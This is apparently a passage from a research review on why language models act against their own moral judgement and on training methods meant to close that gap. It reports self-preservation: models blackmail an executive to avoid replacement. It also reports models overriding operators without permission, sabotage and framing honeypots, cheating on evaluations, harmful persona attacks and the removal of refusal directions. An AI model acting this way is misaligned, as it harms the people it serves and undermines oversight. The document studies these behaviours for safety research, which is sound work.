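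Meta's Llama model and Tulu 3 started from the same pretrained model, Llama 3.1 8B, and differ only in their post-training, which turns a pretrained model into an assistant. On the same scenarios, Meta's model had an excess 2.7 points larger than Tulu 3's (interval 1.7 to 3.7), so pretraining alone does not determine whether a model acts on its own judgement. The difference arises early in post-training, because Tulu 3 had no detectable gap even after supervised fine-tuning, the first stage. But the two recipes differ in their data, methods and prompt formats, and nobody has yet tested which of these matters.

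Preference learning may contribute separately. Even when there was no incentive to choose the forbidden option, DPO increased both Ai2 models' tendency to favour it more when acting than when judging. The increase was 1.1 points in OLMo-3 and 1.7 in Tulu 3.

### Thinking before acting

If a model acts badly because it acts too quickly, asking it to think first should help. Reblitz-Richardson had OLMo-3 and Meta's Llama reason for up to 512 tokens about what was at stake before choosing. For comparison, the models also restated the situation in detail without evaluating it, under the same limit.

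Moral reasoning lowered the probability of the forbidden option more than restating did, by 8 points in OLMo-3 and 35 points in Llama. The figures are not comparable, because OLMo-3 usually ran out of space before it finished reasoning, while Llama usually finished. In OLMo-3, extending the restatement with one sentence that named the relevant norm had about a third of the effect of moral reasoning, so some of the benefit may come from noticing that the situation raises a moral issue, the first of James Rest's four components of moral action.

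Reasoning made the models less likely to break rules by about the same proportion whether or not they had anything to gain, so it did not specifically counteract temptation. OLMo-3's probability of breaking the rule fell to 72 percent of its original value under pressure and 73 percent without pressure. Llama's fell to 30 and 32 percent.

This is not always an improvement. In nearly all of the original scenarios, following the rule was also the less harmful choice, so Reblitz-Richardson created 264 scenarios in which following a written approval procedure would let someone who was absent suffer an imminent loss. The model could follow the procedure, openly break it to prevent the loss, or contact the approver, which would follow the rule but be too late to help. The model gained nothing by breaking the procedure.

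Reasoning made all three models tested on these scenarios less likely to protect the absent person. With reasoning, OLMo-3 followed the procedure more often, and Llama contacted the approver more often. GPT-OSS-20B departed from the procedure in 54 percent of scenarios without reasoning and 25 percent with it. It switched directly between departing from the procedure and following it in 44 cases, and in 42 of those it switched to following it. Reblitz-Richardson checked ten of the scenarios by hand and would have departed from the procedure in nine.

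Developers may prefer an AI agent that respects approval procedures, since one that ignores them whenever it expects to prevent harm would be hard to supervise. But the result shows that closing the gap between a model's judgement and its action does not guarantee good conduct. In most of the clear cases, the verdict GPT-OSS-20B gave separately after similar reasoning came to match the action it chose after reasoning, and both favoured a rule that let someone suffer a loss.

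### Why other studies report such different numbers

In the closest earlier experiment (Strakhov and Claude, 2025), models reversed their choice in 47.6 percent of paired cases when they went from discussing a dilemma to acting in it. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 19 percent because it includes changes in either direction. Each choice was also a single random draw, so some of the reversals would probably have occurred even if the researchers had asked the same question twice.

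In *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) compared seven models' general values with their choices. They asked each model whether it agreed with each of 56 values, such as loyalty and social power, in settings such as work in India or religion in the United States. The model then chose between an action that expressed the value and one that rejected it. Agreement between the two answers ranged from 0.18 for GPT-3.5 to 0.56 for GPT-4o-mini, on a scale from 0 to 1.

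The score makes the gap look larger than it is. It is an F1 score, which here ignores every case where the model endorses a value and chooses the action that expresses it. Models endorse most values, so the score leaves out most of their consistent answers. Across all cases, GPT-3.5's two answers matched 81 percent of the time and GPT-4o-mini's matched 85 percent of the time.

Some mismatches between what a model endorses and what it does are not moral failures. In one case, a model endorsed loyalty and then chose to criticise members of its religious group publicly when it disagreed with them. A person can value loyalty without thinking it requires supporting the group in everything. Reblitz-Richardson's method avoids this problem because the model judges the specific action it later takes or refuses.

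*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models a standard questionnaire about ten values, then had them choose among four responses to real requests for advice from Reddit, each expressing a different value. The importance that models gave to a value in the questionnaire correlated at only 0.32 with how often they chose responses expressing it. The correlation was 0.41 for 47 people who did the same tasks, so the models were only slightly less consistent than people. Each correlation rests on just ten values. A low correlation does not necessarily mean that anyone acted against their judgement, since someone may care little about security in general and still advise a friend with heavy debts to keep a steady job.

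A second experiment in the same study comes closer to testing whether models that recognise a fitting action also choose it. Four models identified the action that best fitted a given value 89 percent of the time on average. They did slightly worse when told to choose as a person who held that value would. The largest drop was 6.6 points, for Gemini 2.5 Pro on the value of achievement.

The answers a model is allowed to give also affect the size of the gap. Another paper titled *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared the values that 24 models stated with their choices in moral dilemmas. When the models could answer "depends" or "equal" to questions about their values, the correlation for the largest Llama 3.1 model rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. When they could also give those answers in the dilemmas, the correlations for many models fell to around zero or below,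 because the models seldom committed to a choice. Forcing a model to choose can therefore make its stated values and its choices appear to conflict when it hardly has a preference.

### Naming the violation and going ahead

A model can also call an action wrong and take it within a single response. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) reports tests of 16 models from several developers in simulated companies. In the best-known scenario, a model manages a company's email and has instructions to serve American interests. It learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to replace it that afternoon with a system that has different goals. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted blackmail in 96 percent of runs, and GPT-4.1 in 80 percent. Models acknowledged in their written reasoning that their actions were unethical before taking them.

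These scenarios had a control condition similar to Reblitz-Richardson's twins. None of the models misbehaved when they faced neither a threat of replacement nor a conflict over goals. When they faced either, direct orders against misbehaving often failed to stop them.

The researchers deliberately removed nearly every other way for the model to protect its goal, so the rates don't estimate how often models behave like this at work. The rates also count blackmail whether or not the model first called it wrong. A model's written reasoning may not reflect what caused its action.

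In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) report that Anthropic has since made substantial progress on the original blackmail tests, but their new simulations found other kinds of misconduct. They try to distinguish models that don't recognise a harm from models that recognise it and proceed anyway, because the two need different safeguards. Teaching better judgement might help the first kind but is unlikely to be enough for the second.

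### Is choosing from a menu an action?

One objection to experiments like the one with Dana is that picking a letter does not do anything. The model may be judging the case a second time, so the experiment would compare two judgements rather than a judgement and an action. Reblitz-Richardson partly accepts this objection for the scenarios in which a user pushes back, where the "action" is just a final answer, and leaves them out of the main test.

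The distinction is less sharp for a language model than for a person, because a model acts by writing text, known as a tool call, that software then carries out. Researchers can therefore test whether a model's choice from a menu predicts its tool call. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) did this with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, using conflicts in which the model had to cause harm or give up a goal.

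In the first test, the researchers inserted a menu choice into the conversation as if the model had made it, then asked the model to act. The model made the harmful tool call about 98 percent of the time after a harmful choice and 3 percent after a refusal. This suggests that menu choices predict actions very well, but the model could see the inserted choice and may have acted only to stay consistent with it.

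They then put 94 conflicts into short stories and varied the form in which the model had to answer. The probability of the harmful option was 37.5 percent when the model chose between two labels. The model chose harm in 47.8 percent of responses when it described its next step in a sentence, and in 73.8 percent when it had to make a tool call. Testing a model with a choice between labels can therefore make it look considerably safer than it is.

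Spelling out the situation in the prompt can make a model look more dangerous. In a simulated mailbox, the model took the harmful action in 45.3 percent of runs when the prompt said that this was the only way to protect its goal, and in 25.4 percent when it had to work that out itself. When it also had to find the relevant emails, the rate fell to 2.8 percent. But the model rarely refused in that version either, and in 84 percent of runs it neither caused the harm nor declined to. The low rate is therefore weak evidence of what the model would do if it became better at finding information.

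These figures come from one model and compare different ways of choosing. They do not measure a judgement-action gap, because Jaipersaud and Creager never asked the model which option was right. They do show that the objection is correct about the size of the gap, since we can't tell from an experiment with menus how often a model will misbehave when it has real tools.

There is better evidence that a model choosing an action from a menu is doing more than repeating its verdict. *Says Block, Still Acts* pushed a model's internal state towards the verdict BLOCK, and this hardly affected which action the model selected. If selecting an action were just another way of giving the verdict, the push should have affected both.

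### Recognising harm and refusing to help

Similar experiments have looked at what happens inside models when they refuse harmful requests. A model's internal state is a long list of numbers, and researchers can often find a pattern of changes to those numbers, called a direction, that corresponds to a concept. They can then add the pattern while the model is running to see what it affects.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal. Pushing a model along the harmfulness direction could make it treat a harmless request as harmful, while pushing it along the refusal direction tended to make it refuse without changing its judgement of the request. Models can therefore comply with requests they internally judge harmful, and can also refuse ones they judge harmless. *Decided Upstream, Written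 Late* (2026) describes a similar separation in a multilingual model, which detects harm in its middle layers and produces the refusal mainly in later ones. *HARC* (2026) proposes fine-tuning that links the two directions, to make models harder to trick into helping with harmful requests.

An earlier paper, *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026), traces the separation between moral judgement and refusal in OLMo-3 to different stages of training. The model's representation of moral content forms during pretraining and largely survives post-training, while its refusal direction comes mostly from post-training. Removing that direction lowered the refusal rate from 25 percent to zero but barely changed the model's moral judgements.

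Reblitz-Richardson copied parts of OLMo-3's internal state between the requests in 42 matched pairs to find out what information refusal depends on. Copying 16 directions of moral information reproduced 66 percent of the effect that copying the whole state had on the model's moral verdict, but only 24 percent of the effect on refusal. Copying a single harm direction reproduced 33 percent of the effect on refusal. OLMo-3 seems to judge using a broad range of moral information but refuse based mainly on a narrow signal of harm, although 42 pairs are too few to measure the difference precisely.

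If OLMo-3 chose its actions the same way it refuses requests, its judgement-action gap should be smallest when the forbidden option would hurt someone. The gap was not noticeably smaller in those scenarios, but there were too few of them to detect anything but a very large difference.

In Meta's Llama model, copying moral information affected refusals about as much as verdicts (85 and 79 percent), and removing the refusal direction lowered accuracy in moral judgement from 75 to 60 percent. Judging and refusing therefore overlap much more in Llama than in OLMo-3, yet Llama also acts against its own judgement under pressure. This suggests that a shared moral representation is not enough to make a model act on what it judges right, though the evidence is indirect because refusing a harmful request is a different task from resisting temptation.

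## Training a model to give ethical advice and explain its reasons

Anthropic has run a nearly direct test of whether learning to judge conduct improves a model's own conduct. It trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, then observed what the model did when it faced one itself. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes this work, which began after Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in simulated companies.

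The tests for misconduct were honeypots, scenarios that give a model a goal and an unethical way to reach it. In the three main ones, the model could blackmail somebody, sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22 percent of the time on average.

### Good actions, good reasons and advice

Kutasov and colleagues tried the obvious remedy, which was to train the model on examples of good conduct in similar situations. They generated new honeypots, had the model respond, and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which it did not misbehave. Fine-tuning on these reduced misconduct only to 15 percent.

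*Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) reports a similarly disappointing result. Training a Llama model on simulated tool use raised its rate of leaking information from 4.6 to about 24 percent, and filtering harmful actions out of the training data hardly helped.

Kutasov and colleagues also tried selecting transcripts with the preference model that Anthropic used as a judge in reinforcement learning. This worked even worse. They think the judge, like Claude itself, was poor at judging what behaviour was appropriate in these situations. Poor judgement may therefore have been part of the original problem. In one transcript, a model called blackmail "an ethical gray area" and then went ahead with it.

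They then gave the model extra instructions when generating responses, and removed those instructions before training. The best set of instructions was to be open about uncertainty, oppose deception and leave final decisions to people. In these responses the model still resisted the temptation to misbehave, but it explained its ethical reasons more fully. Training on these responses reduced misconduct to about 3 percent.

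In the last dataset, the user faces the dilemma and the model gives advice. In one example, a security engineer at an electricity grid asks whether automated defences should be able to affect more of the network without human approval. Claude declines to name a threshold, explains why people who know the grid should decide, and suggests ways to speed up approval. The table compares the results and gives dataset sizes in millions of tokens (words or word fragments).

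| Training data | Size | Misconduct (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22 |
| Good conduct in honeypots | 30 | 15 |
| Good conduct with ethical reasons | 30 | about 3 |
| The same, with more examples | 85 | about 1 |
| Advice to users | 3 | about 1 |

Training on the ethical advice worked as well in the tests as training on a dataset 28 times larger, although the advice data contained only conversations with users and the tests required the model to use software tools.

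Kutasov and colleagues conclude that reasons matter more than actions. Their honeypot comparison does not fully isolate the effect of reasons, because the extra instructions also changed the values that the responses expressed. For example, a response that leaves the decision to people teaches deference as well as explanation. The researchers also report the best of several sets of instructions, which probably overstates the result a little. Dataset size does not explain the difference, since the results were similar when they cut each dataset to 8,000 transcripts.

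Anthropic also has an automated assessment that looks for a wider range of misconduct. Training on honeypots did not improve a model's results on it, while the model trained on advice had the best overall score. Honeypot training showed the same weakness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which almost never blackmails anyone but misbehaves much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training.

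Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the research, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test. For Haiku 4.5 this is weak evidence of good character, because it was also trained on honeypots. Later models were not, but Lynch and colleagues found new scenarios in which several of them overrode their operators without permission. Those models told the operators afterwards.

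### How Anthropic produced the advice

Claude wrote nearly all of the training data, following Claude's constitution, a long document in which Anthropic describes how the model should think and behave. There were six steps:

1. Divide the constitution into sections.
2. For each section, invent situations in which a user needs help with a difficult problem, such as a copyright dispute about AI-generated content.
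3. Have Claude draft the user's request.
4. Have Claude review the request and make it more realistic.
5. Generate a response, with instructions to follow the constitution.
6. Show Claude the whole conversation and the relevant section, and have it rewrite the response to fit that section as closely as possible.

Leaving out the fourth step raised misconduct to only 2 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. Leaving out the sixth raised it to 19 percent, close to the original 22. Giving advice was therefore not enough by itself, even when the model had instructions to follow the constitution.

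The sixth step resembles the self-critique in Constitutional AI. Claude could evidently improve its own draft when given the relevant text, and the training then taught it to write that way without the text. But the ablation does not show what the rewriting improved. It may have corrected bad advice, added reasons or made Claude's values more explicit.

The advice was also closer in subject to the tests than its format suggests. Anthropic's process began with a summary of the behaviour it wanted to prevent, a model's willingness to take extreme action to advance its own interests. The engineer's question is about human control over automated systems, which a model also undermines when it blackmails someone to avoid replacement. The broader assessment is therefore better evidence of generalisation than the honeypots are.

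### Documents and stories about good behaviour

Kutasov and colleagues suspected that the advice worked because it taught ethical reasoning, so they tried teaching the constitution more directly. Before a model's chat training, they trained it on documents written by Claude, including blog posts and podcast transcripts about the constitution, and on stories about AIs that behave well. A large set of these reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. (The starting model was different, so these figures are not comparable with those in the table.)

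Many of the stories described ordinary difficult conversations and narrated how the AI set boundaries or coped with criticism. None were about blackmail. Adding about 12,000 of these stories to the other documents reduced misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3.

Their explanation is that a model in an unfamiliar situation falls back on what it learned in pretraining about how AIs behave, some of which comes from science fiction. In line with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in a scenario had a name other than Claude.

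The stories were compared with a model that skipped this stage of training, so some of their benefit may not depend on the AIs in them behaving well. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a useful control, in which OpenAI trained one model on 340 million tokens about AIs that behave well and another on the same amount about AIs that behave badly. After both had learned to reason, they scored about the same on most realistic chat tests, and both did at least as well as a model trained on neither set. Perhaps any documents about AI misconduct make a model more alert to it.

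On the blackmail test, however, the documents about good AIs helped more. OpenAI's documents described choices in fictional scenarios but did not teach a constitution, and its models had no safety training. The results therefore do not contradict Anthropic's, but they show why a control with bad examples matters.

A model can also learn about a character without adopting it. After the document training, Anthropic's models answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believe. This difference persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5.

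### Do the values last?

The benefits of the constitutional documents lasted through further reinforcement learning in Anthropic's experiments. This was an easy test, because that training also rewarded harmless behaviour.

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) used 190 million tokens of documents to teach a model a fictional charter for assigning crews to trading ships. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter's choice was also the cheapest. In new cases where the charter's choice was not the cheapest, the model followed the charter 90 percent of the time.

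The researchers then replaced just 164 of the examples with ones that favoured the cheapest crew over the charter's choice. After this change, the model followed the charter only 13 percent of the time, but in conversation it endorsed the charter about as often as before. Contrary examples also weakened the effect of documents promoting profit, so the problem is not specific to good values.

The model was also less reliable at learning rules from the charter documents that the fine-tuning never demonstrated. It followed two such rules 53 percent of the time with the documents and 19 percent of the time without them.

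Reinforcement learning can work against a model's values more directly, by rewarding misconduct. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, taught OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b a constitution through documents, examples and rewards. The constitution included rules against causing harm and gaming evaluations. It also included preferences for America and certain cheeses, which made it easy to check whether the model had learned the constitution. They then rewarded the model for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems.

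After 60 training steps, the original model gave harmful answers to 82 percent of these requests and the character-trained models to 60 percent. By 120 steps the rates were about the same. Continuing to reward the character-trained models for following the constitution on other requests slowed the rise in harmful answers, but they still reached 65 percent.

The character-trained models still seemed to remember their rules. Before 92 percent of their harmful answers, they argued that the rules did not apply, for example because a shiv is "just a small weapon". The original model did this before only 34 percent of its harmful answers. This resembles the rationalisation that Jonathan Haidt describes in people. But character training had taught these models to discuss the constitution in their reasoning, and they may have kept doing so even though their conclusions had changed.

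Khursheed and colleagues also tested whether giving reasons for rules makes the rules more durable. One constitution gave no reasons, another told the model to follow the rules because they were its rules, and a third derived them from American interests. The reasons made little difference. But this is a poor test of whether good ethical reasons help, because the third constitution based its rule against harm on the need for the world to trust American AI. The researchers also trained only one model on each constitution.

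Their results also did not reproduce one of Anthropic's main findings. Before training with any contrary rewards, two of the three character-trained models behaved somewhat worse than the original model on agentic-misalignment tests, and the third behaved about the same. The reason is unclear because the model was small and its training differed from Anthropic's.

Some effects of the character training did last. After learning to cheat on programming tasks, the character-trained models still cheated about half as often as the original model on simple writing tasks. After learning to answer the harmful requests, they lied hardly more than before, while the original model lied more.

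*Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern at OpenAI. The researchers rewarded a model for traits such as honesty and openness to correction in realistic conversations. Many of these involved giving advice, as in Anthropic's data. The model did better than a comparison model, trained with the same amount of computation, on 44 of 53 evaluations, including tests of deception and reward hacking. Training only on conversations about health also improved behaviour in other areas.

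The researchers then fine-tuned the model on bad medical advice. Its medical answers worsened only somewhat less than those of a comparison model, but its behaviour outside medicine worsened far less. The comparison model had received no reinforcement learning, so some of the difference may come from reinforcement learning in general rather than from training on ethical advice. Still, both studies suggest that training in good values protects behaviour much better when later training does not target that behaviour directly.

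An attacker can also tell a model to play an unscrupulous character, without changing its training. *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (Singh, 2026) tested this with Gemma-2-27B. In training, the model played the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player can cooperate with or exploit the other. It was rewarded for its results and for the quality of its moral reasoning, which Claude graded. In some of these games, the model was told to adopt an amoral persona.

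Singh then gave the model 205 scenarios, each with four possible actions rated from 0 to 1 for harm, deception and similar faults. Amoral personas raised the untrained model's average rating by 0.175 and the trained model's by 0.030. For a model trained with random rewards instead of grades for moral reasoning, the rise was 0.168, so exposure to the personas during training does not explain the improvement.

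Famous characters remained a problem. Telling the trained model to act as Lord Varys, a schemer from *Game of Thrones*, raised its rating from 0.045 to 0.167, while a generic fictional persona hardly changed it. The training included generic personas but not Varys, which may explain part of the difference.

The trained model also became worse at judging whether conduct was wrong or reasonable. It answered about 67 percent of 200 questions correctly, compared with 78 percent for the untrained model. This would be surprising if better conduct depended on better judgement, because the trained model's conduct under attack had improved. However, both sets of scenarios were hypothetical, and nobody has checked Claude's grades against human moral judgements.

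### Judgement, character or style?

Anthropic's advice-trained model may behave better because it judges better. Kutasov and colleagues describe Claude Sonnet 4 as poorly calibrated, so it had room to improve. In a sample transcript produced after the training, the model considers five ways to respond to its planned replacement, rejects blackmail as a betrayal of basic ethical principles, and accepts the decision.

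But a model can still judge behaviour well after it stops behaving well. Baines and colleagues' model kept endorsing a charter it no longer followed. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) found that after harmful fine-tuning, models complied with most harmful requests, but classifiers could still identify which requests were harmful from the models' internal states.

The advice may instead teach the model a character, in which case a few examples of good behaviour could bring out many related traits. In *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small models on 500 examples from a single category of harm, such as harassment, along with ordinary helpful responses. The models became safer in other categories too. They also tended to agree with the ethical theory behind their examples. For instance, a model trained on consequentialist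 responses agreed more with consequentialist statements than with statements about duty.

Bad character seems to spread in a similar way. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes models that became broadly misaligned after training on insecure code. Retraining such a model on health data weakened an internal feature that the researchers call a "toxic persona", though not to its original level. The spread may be uneven, since models in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) misbehaved more on questions that invited advice than on questions about their worldview.

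The model may also have learned a style of answer, since it practised writing out options and weighing them, and does the same before acting in the honeypots. This habit could be useful, but it can also support bad conduct, as it did when the character-trained models argued for harmful answers. Claude's constitution, which *Constitutional adapters* (2026) reproduces, puts ethical practice above ethical theorising.

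Anthropic's experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, because advice is itself something the model produces. The training taught the model to imitate whole responses, which combined judgements, values and a writing style. It did not reward or correct verdicts.

A better experiment would train copies of one model on the same number of examples, using the same dilemmas wherever possible. Each copy would learn to produce one of the following:

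- a one-word verdict on a proposed action, with a reward for correct verdicts
- a recommendation without reasons
- a recommendation with reasons, as in Anthropic's data
- equally careful advice about practical choices with no moral content, such as which database to use

Researchers would train a fifth copy on stories about an AI of good character that contained no similar dilemmas. They would then give every copy matched cases to judge as an observer and to act on as the agent. When acting, the copy would make real tool calls instead of choosing from a menu. Researchers would repeat some tests under a different AI name, which should weaken the effect of a character tied to the name Claude. They would repeat others without letting the model write anything before it acts, which should weaken the effect of a style.

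If the copy trained on one-word verdicts judged new cases more accurately and also behaved better, and a copy trained on shuffled verdicts improved less, that would be good evidence that learning to judge improves conduct. The experiment should start with a model that still misjudges some of the cases, as Claude Sonnet 4 does, because a model that already recognises blackmail as wrong has little to learn from verdicts.
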